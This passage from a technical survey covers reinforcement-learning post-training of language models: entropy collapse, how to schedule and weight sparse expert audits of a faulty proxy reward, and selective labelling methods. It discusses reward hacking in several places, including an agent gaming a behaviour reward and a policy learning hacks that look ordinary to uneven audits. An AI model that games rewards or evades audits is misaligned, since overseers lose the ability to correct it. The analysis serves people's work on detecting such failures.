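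Preserving entropy also doesn't guarantee a working model. In one of the paper's experiments, with clipping almost removed, an entropy bonus drove entropy up rapidly, although maths accuracy still reached 46.0%, compared with 44.9% for GRPO. Yu and colleagues saw a worse outcome with Clip-Cov on a 7-billion-parameter model: accuracy on MATH500 fell from 60.8% at step 3,600 to 0.2% at step 4,000. The model's answers grew until they hit the length limit, and the share with a properly marked final answer fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. Nearly every answer then failed, so most groups had no differences in reward to learn from, and Clip-Cov had few updates to act on. On the 3-billion-parameter model, Clip-Cov had the best average accuracy of the six methods while ending with some of the lowest entropy. Each result comes from a single run.

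### Five versions of a search agent

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) gives an unusually detailed account of failed attempts to control entropy. The project trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, to answer questions by searching Wikipedia over several turns.

The first version had no entropy control. Entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps, and the answers in each group became so alike that their rewards no longer differed and learning stalled. The run did not crash, and the reward curve still looked acceptable.

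The second and third versions added a constant entropy bonus. A large coefficient drove the outputs into incoherent noise. Verma reports in one place that the collapse returned with the smaller coefficient, and in another that there was a slower explosion after a temporary peak. Verma concludes that a constant bonus has no stable setting, because the pressure towards collapse changes during training.

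In the bandit theory, every positive τ has a stable fixed point, but that theory assumes fixed rewards, whereas GRPO rescales rewards as the policy changes. With 16 answers per group and accept-or-reject rewards, dividing by the standard deviation makes the effective difference in reward about 1.9 when half of the answers are accepted and almost 3.9 when rejections are rare. A bonus that keeps the losing behaviour at 7.6% with the smaller difference would keep it at only about 0.7% with the larger one. A constant coefficient can therefore be adequate early in training and too weak later, even without the effects of shared parameters.

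The fourth version used Clip-Higher, which delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. Verma warns that such a delay can look like a solution in a short test run.

The fifth version used Clip-Cov on 0.02% of tokens, with a band from 1 to 5, an upper clipping limit of 1.28 and no entropy bonus. Entropy rose and fell in shrinking swings, reached about 0.73, then declined slowly to about 0.64 by step 750. That is more than three times the first version's starting value, so Clip-Cov raised entropy above its original level. Verma recorded only some of these values and interpolated the curves between them.

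Whether the fifth version answered questions better is less clear. Between steps 500 and 750, accuracy rose by 8.4 percentage points on one set of questions and 5.6 on another, but each set had only about 36 questions, so the gains amount to three questions and two. The best score on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, was 66.7% on the small sample, but two later evaluations with 500 questions gave 44.0% and 55.6%. The fifth version also used a reward that gave credit for good search behaviour only when the answer was correct, so Clip-Cov may not be the only reason it was stable. Verma had added that condition after an earlier reward led the agent to collect points for its behaviour while its answers got worse.

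## Scheduling learning, exploration and audits

Entropy controls keep alternatives in the policy's outputs for longer, so auditors have more chances to see them. A developer can get a similar effect without changing the objective by auditing earlier or slowing the first updates.

### Earlier audits and slower learning

In the two-output example, the proxy reward gives A 0.5 and B 0, although B's true value is 1. Auditing 1% of 10,000 rollouts gives about 100 audits. If the model trained on the proxy reward alone, an average of only 1.4 of those audits would be of B. Two thirds of B's appearances would come in the first 1,000 steps, as its probability fell from 50% to 2.3%.

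If the developer instead spends the same 100 audits on the first 1,000 rollouts, an audit rate of 10%, the expected number of informative audits rises to about 9.5. Each correction is also smaller because the reward is divided by 0.1 instead of 0.01, so an audit of a rare B moves the logit gap by about 1 instead of 10.

Cutting the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.01 gives the same two figures. The policy follows the same path ten times as slowly, so at step 10,000 it reaches the point it would have reached at step 1,000 with the higher rate.

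The table compares these schedules with two compromises. Every schedule uses about 100 audits in 10,000 steps. The natural gradient gains by a larger factor, up to ten, but starts from a much lower figure.

| Schedule | Correction to a rare B, plain gradient | Expected informative audits, plain gradient | Runs with none | Expected informative audits, natural gradient | Runs with none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
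| 1% of all rollouts | 10 | 1.4 | 24% | 0.14 | 87% |
| 10% of the first 1,000, then none | 1 | 9.5 | under 0.01% | 1.4 | 25% |
| 1% of all rollouts, learning rate 0.01 | 1 | 9.5 | under 0.01% | 1.4 | 25% |
| 5% of the first 1,000, then 0.56% | 2, then 18 | 5.0 | 0.7% | 0.7 | 50% |
| 1% of all rollouts, learning rate 0.01 for the first 1,000 steps | 1, then 10 | 4.7 | 0.9% | 1.4 | 25% |

If the developer uses every audit early, later training can undo the benefit, because the inverse-probability correction changes rewards only while audits continue and the cheap reward itself stays wrong. On the average path, the first 1,000 steps raise B's probability to 97.7%. After the audits stop, the cheap reward lowers it to 50% over the next 1,000 steps and to about 0.3% by step 10,000. To keep the benefit, the developer would have to stop training at step 1,000, repair the cheap reward using what the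 audits found, or save some audits for later.

Early audits also miss errors that appear later. If a hack starts out in one rollout in 10,000, the first 1,000 rollouts contain 0.1 hacks on average, and auditing 10% of those rollouts would catch 0.01. If the hack then spreads, no audits are left to catch it.

A lower learning rate avoids both problems but slows useful learning as much as harmful learning. Even if experts graded every rollout, raising B from 50% to 90% would take about 2,660 steps instead of 266. A temporary cut delays learning much less. In the last row of the table, the 1,000 slow steps achieve as much as 100 normal ones, so the run loses 900 normal steps' worth of learning.

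A smaller step size isn't a complete remedy. The plain gradient already takes smaller steps as the policy becomes deterministic, which is why it eventually reaches the better output. But in experiments by Chung and colleagues, a policy trained with the plain gradient and a negative baseline could still get stuck near the worse output.

### Sampling from a broader distribution

Another remedy guarantees every output a minimum chance of being sampled, however unlikely the policy makes it. A fixed share γ of rollouts comes from a broader distribution, such as a uniform choice among all K outputs. The sampling distribution is then

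μ(y) = (1 − γ) π(y) + γ/K

To keep the average update correct, the optimiser multiplies each rollout's contribution by π(y)/μ(y), a reweighting called *importance sampling*. Combining importance sampling with the natural gradient gives EXP3, a classic bandit algorithm.

Chung and colleagues prove that the natural gradient reaches the best output if the smallest sampling probability, ε, falls more slowly than 1/√t. On average, the best output's logit gains on the others by a constant amount per step, whatever the current policy, and no single update is larger than a constant divided by ε. The chance that the logit has fallen far behind this average after t steps is therefore at most exp(−c t ε²), where c is a constant, and this tends to zero if t ε² grows without limit. But c is inversely proportional to the square of the largest reward, so audited rewards of 100 instead of 1 can multiply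 the number of steps the proof requires by 10,000.

In the two-output example, choosing 10% of rollouts uniformly keeps B's sampling probability at or above 5%. With the natural gradient and a 1% audit rate, the expected number of informative audits over 10,000 steps rises from 0.14 to about 5.1, and the share of runs with no informative audits falls from 87% to 0.6%. However, a single audit of a rare B can now move the gap by almost 200, and a mistaken approval would move it as far.

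The plain gradient has the opposite problem. Minimum sampling raises the expected number of audits of B from 1.4 to 6.3, but importance sampling gives them less weight when B is rare. At B's final probability of 0.2%, the weight is about 0.04, so an audit moves the gap by 0.4 instead of 10. Corrections become smaller and more frequent, but the average speed of recovery doesn't change.

Chung and colleagues mapped how drawing half of the samples uniformly affects the gradient's variance in a problem with three outputs. Compared with sampling from the policy, it raised the variance when the policy was close to uniform and lowered it when the policy was nearly deterministic. They argue that the nearly deterministic region matters more, because policies get stuck there.

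A language model that chose tokens uniformly at random would produce gibberish. A frozen copy of the starting model is a more plausible source of variety, but its long answers can get very small weights. Suppose the frozen copy writes an answer of 1,000 tokens, and the trained policy gives each token a probability 1% lower than the copy does. The answer is about 23,000 times less likely under the trained policy. With γ at 10%, its weight is about 0.0004, so even an audit that finds an excellent answer hardly changes the policy. Leaving out the weight would strengthen the update, but the average update would no longer match the one from full expert grading.

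### Independent runs

Repeating the whole run guards against a single run failing. Mei, Dai and colleagues prove that, with enough natural-gradient runs, at least one almost certainly reaches the best output exponentially fast. They also use their theory to explain why the same algorithm can succeed with one random seed and fail with another. They consider this an unavoidable consequence of using fast methods such as TRPO and PPO.

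When audits are sparse, using several runs as insurance works only if each run has its own audit budget. At a 1% audit rate, the 22 natural-gradient runs needed for a 95% chance of an informative audit would use about 2,200 audits. If each run's audits were concentrated in its first 1,000 rollouts, three runs and 300 audits would be enough. Dividing a single budget of 100 audits among several runs doesn't help, because the expected number of informative audits across all the runs stays at 0.14. The chance of getting none is still 87%, and each correction becomes larger.

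The theorem also assumes that the developer can tell which run is best. In the two-output example, one audit of each final policy would usually be enough to tell. If two runs instead produced good answers 60% and 70% of the time, the developer would need about 350 audits of each to tell them apart reliably.

Runs that start from the same pretrained model are not fully independent. If that model almost never produces a good behaviour, every run starts with the same low chance of producing it, and changing the random seed does little to help.

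### Rolling back after a collapse

A developer can also wait for signs of collapse and then reverse it. In *Long-MDR*, Tai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter research agent that answers questions by searching the web and inspecting images, with up to 75 rounds of tool use per question. Another language model scored each final answer against a known correct answer. During training, entropy fell sharply and the score stopped improving, while the agent kept repeating a narrow set of research strategies.

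Their rescue procedure compares moving averages of entropy H and outcome score a, taken w updates apart. It detects a collapse if both conditions hold for several checks in a row:

H(u − w) − H(u) ≥ δ_H  and  |a(u) − a(u − w)| ≤ δ_a

where u is the current update and the two δ values are thresholds. Entropy must therefore have fallen by a set amount while the score stayed almost flat. The second condition is there because entropy should also fall when a policy becomes confident in something useful. The procedure then restores the policy and the optimiser from a checkpoint before the collapse, raises the entropy bonus to 0.005 and cuts the learning rate from 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.5 × 10⁻⁶. Tai and colleagues chose not to use a strong bonus from the start, because early training already explores a great deal and extra pressure could disrupt newly learned behaviour.

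Training resumed from step 20. Entropy eventually recovered, the policy moved away from its starting model more slowly, and validation scores rose above those of the original continuation. At step 25, the agent answered 42.3% of questions correctly on BrowseComp-V³, a set of difficult visual browsing questions, with a limit of 75 rounds of tool use. It scored 35.7% in the final evaluation, where the limit was 50 rounds, so the limit has a large effect on the score. The rescue changed the bonus and the learning rate together in one main run, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

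This trigger should not fire while the cheap reward is still rising, however fast entropy is falling. In the two-output example, the average cheap reward rises from 0.25 to 0.49 over the first 1,000 steps, as B nearly disappears. The reward flattens only after most of the chances to audit B have gone. In the near-miss experiment by Egashira and colleagues, the verifier accepted almost everything by about step 50, so the trigger might fire then if entropy was still falling.

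Even a timely rollback would not correct the cheap reward. In the example, suppose a run ends without an informative audit and the developer returns the policy to 50/50 for another 10,000 steps and 100 audits. The chance of failure is again 24%. Cutting the learning rate by a quarter, as Tai and colleagues did, reduces that to 16%. A higher audit rate after the rollback would help more, because the policy is again producing the behaviour the audits are meant to find.

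The developer could also replace the proxy score in the trigger with the average audit result, but that average would be noisy. Tai and colleagues collected 512 rollouts per step, so auditing 1% of them would give about 26 audits in five steps. If half of the audited answers were good, the difference between two five-step averages would have a standard error of 14 percentage points, so a real improvement of 10 points could easily look like no improvement.

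### When to pay for a reward

The audits discussed so far are random within each stage of training. In active reinforcement learning, the agent decides when to request to see a reward, and each request lowers its return. Krueger and colleagues show that, for repeated choices among fixed options, the best strategy is to make requests for a number of steps and then stop for good. If a request isn't worthwhile now, it will be even less worthwhile at the next step, because the agent will know no more and have less time left to use what it learns.

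This supports early audits, but Krueger and colleagues' agent keeps its estimate of each option after it stops observing rewards, whereas training on a faulty proxy reward pulls a policy back towards the error. They also conclude that an agent should try an option it believes to be worse only if it will observe the result. By the same logic, a developer who samples from a broader distribution should audit those rollouts more often, since the proxy reward alone will only score them the same way again.

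Schulze and Evans (2018) explain in *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* why common exploration methods fail when observing rewards costs money. Optimistic methods assume that uncertain options are good, and Thompson sampling draws one plausible version of the problem at random. Both then plan as if the rewards were known, which leaves the agent no reason to pay to observe them. Random exploration also fails, because paying to observe a reward always looks worse in the short run than taking the same action without paying.

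Schulze and Evans tested a planner that simulates how it would use the information it buys. Over 25 small random problems, its average return was 60.2, against 55.7 for a simple rule that buys information on the first N tries of each action. On the largest problem, the simple rule did better (42.9 against 32.9) because the planner could not simulate enough possible futures. The simple rule also benefited from problems in which every reward was about equally noisy.

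They also show that some rewards are never worth querying. If an agent has to pass through a state whatever it does, knowing that state's reward cannot change its decisions. The equivalent for audits is a prompt to which every plausible answer is equally good.

*Monitored decision processes* cover cases in which seeing a reward depends on the agent's situation as well as its willingness to accept a penalty. In an example from *Beyond Optimism* (2024), the agent can press a button to switch monitoring on, but is penalized for doing so. Its best policy is to walk to the goal with monitoring off, because it earns the reward there even if it can't see it. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives the example of a human supervisor who leaves the room. The agent no longer sees any rewards, but its task is still the one the supervisor would have graded. If the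 agent can never see an option's reward, the paper recommends assuming that the reward is as low as possible.

That advice would discourage hacks that experts cannot recognise, but it would also rule out good behaviours that nobody can audit. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) instead fills in missing rewards with a learned model. This still requires some observed rewards, and the paper calls a problem "hopeless" if the rewards are never observable. When audits are sparse, every rollout still receives a proxy reward, but an agent that treats it as the true reward can do worse than one that treats the true reward as missing.

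### How many audits a good learner needs

Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz (2004), in *Minimizing Regret with Label Efficient Prediction*, studied a forecaster that can ask for the truth only a limited number of times. The measure of failure is *regret*, the total loss compared with always choosing the best single option in hindsight. If the forecaster has K options over n rounds and may ask m times, the survey *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) gives the best achievable worst-case regret as being of order

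n √(ln K / m)

when each answer reveals the losses of all K options, and n √(K / m) when it reveals only the chosen option's loss. An audit of a single rollout is closer to the second case. With two options, 10,000 rounds and 100 questions, the two expressions come to about 830 and 1,410, ignoring constants. A policy that stayed on A throughout the two-output example would lose 5,000.

These bounds hold even if the losses change arbitrarily from round to round, as long as the forecaster chooses at random when to ask. Random audits are therefore a reasonable way to guard against errors that could appear at any time. Adding rounds without adding questions does not reduce the average loss per round. With 10,000 possible outputs and 100 audits, the second bound is too loose to be useful.

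Far fewer questions may be enough if the rewards stay fixed. *Query-Reward Tradeoffs in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) shows that about K ln(n)/Δ² questions suffice if the best option's average reward exceeds every other's by at least Δ. For the two-output example, where Δ is 0.5, that is about 74. So a hundred audits are enough to identify B, and the 24% of runs that never audit B fail because all their audits go to the other output. A learner that kept a separate estimate for each output could try B again.

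The required number rises quickly as the options get closer, to about 1,840 if Δ is 0.1. A developer rarely knows Δ in advance, and too small a fixed budget can lead to very high regret. If the budget grows only with the logarithm of the run's length and doesn't depend on Δ, the paper's lower bound on regret contains a factor of exp(1/Δ²). The factor is 55 if Δ is 0.5 and 72 billion if Δ is 0.2.

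Adjusting the audit rate during training avoids fixing the number of audits in advance. In simulations from *Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts* (2023), a forecaster that changed its probability of requesting a label had only slightly higher regret than one that saw every label. The number of labels it used grew more slowly than the number of rounds.

Experts can also give more information per question. *Online Learning with Sublinear Best-Action Queries* (2024) studies questions that reveal the best action, as if the expert wrote the ideal answer instead of grading the model's. For two options and 10,000 rounds, 1,000 such questions give a regret bound of about 139, compared with 745 from the paper's slower-shrinking bound. The guarantee requires about 214 questions or more, so it would not apply to a budget of 100.

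### Choosing what to audit

In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested selective labelling in language-model training. The model wrote eight answers to each maths problem, and an automatic reward accepted those that matched the most common answer. A label gave the correct answer to a problem, which was used to grade all eight attempts. The labelling budget covered 20% of problems. The table gives average accuracy over six maths benchmarks.

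| Labels used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| 20%, chosen at random | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
| 20%, chosen by CARE | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
| All | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

Random labels made almost no difference. Training still rewarded the majority answer on the other 80% of problems, and whenever the majority was wrong, this made the same mistake more likely in later votes.

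CARE, the method of Wang and colleagues, tries to label the problems where knowing the correct answer would change the update most. It measures this change by the distance between the advantages of the model's eight answers under the majority-vote reward and under the true reward. The distance is zero if the majority is right. If five answers share the same wrong result, the distance is 2.8 when the other three are also wrong, 4.9 when one of them is right, and 5.7 when all three are. A label is therefore most valuable when the model still produces the correct answer but a wrong answer outvotes it.

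CARE can't calculate this distance before it has the label, so it predicts the distance with two small classifiers that use the model's internal activations, the lengths of the answers and how far they agree. The first identifies problems where the majority is probably right and keeps their rewards based on the majority answer, giving them less weight when it is less confident. The second estimates how many minority answers are correct in the remaining problems. Of these problems, CARE gets labels for those with the largest predicted distance and drops the others from training. It also trains the classifiers on the new labels.

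Much of the benefit comes from dropping unreliable rewards. Even with random labelling, the model did better when it trained only on the labelled problems. Another method chose which problems to label using the actual distances, which requires knowing the truth in advance, but kept the cheap reward for every other problem. It reached 35.0% on the 4-billion-parameter model, below CARE's 37.1%. A developer with few audits may therefore do better to ignore a doubtful cheap reward than to rely on audits to offset it.

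However, audits are far from rare at a 20% budget. With 64 problems per batch, the classifiers get about 13 new labels per step, whereas a 1% budget would give them roughly two labels every three steps. The experiments also covered only maths and logic problems with definite answers, and agreement between answers means little for a short story or a research plan.

Selective auditing can match the average update of full expert grading only if every output has a known, nonzero probability of being audited and each correction is divided by that probability. CARE is not designed to achieve this match. Auditing only the top-ranked outputs fails the condition because the rest are never audited, and no weighting can correct for that. Auditing the groups with the fewest accepted outputs first also fails it. That strategy still worked well against established hacks, because doing so did not require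 an unbiased average.

Suppose a ninth of outputs look suspicious. Experts audit 5% of those and 0.5% of the others, so the overall audit rate is 1%. If the developer doesn't know the separate rates and divides every correction by 1%, a hack with a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 0 gets an average reward of −4 if it looks suspicious and +0.5 if it doesn't. Training would teach the policy to write hacks that look ordinary.

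Dividing by the correct rates brings both averages to zero. If 90% of hacks look suspicious, the scheme also catches 4.6 times as many hacks as uniform random audits, and the extra variance per hack falls from 99 to 37. If only 10% look suspicious, the extra variance rises to 181.
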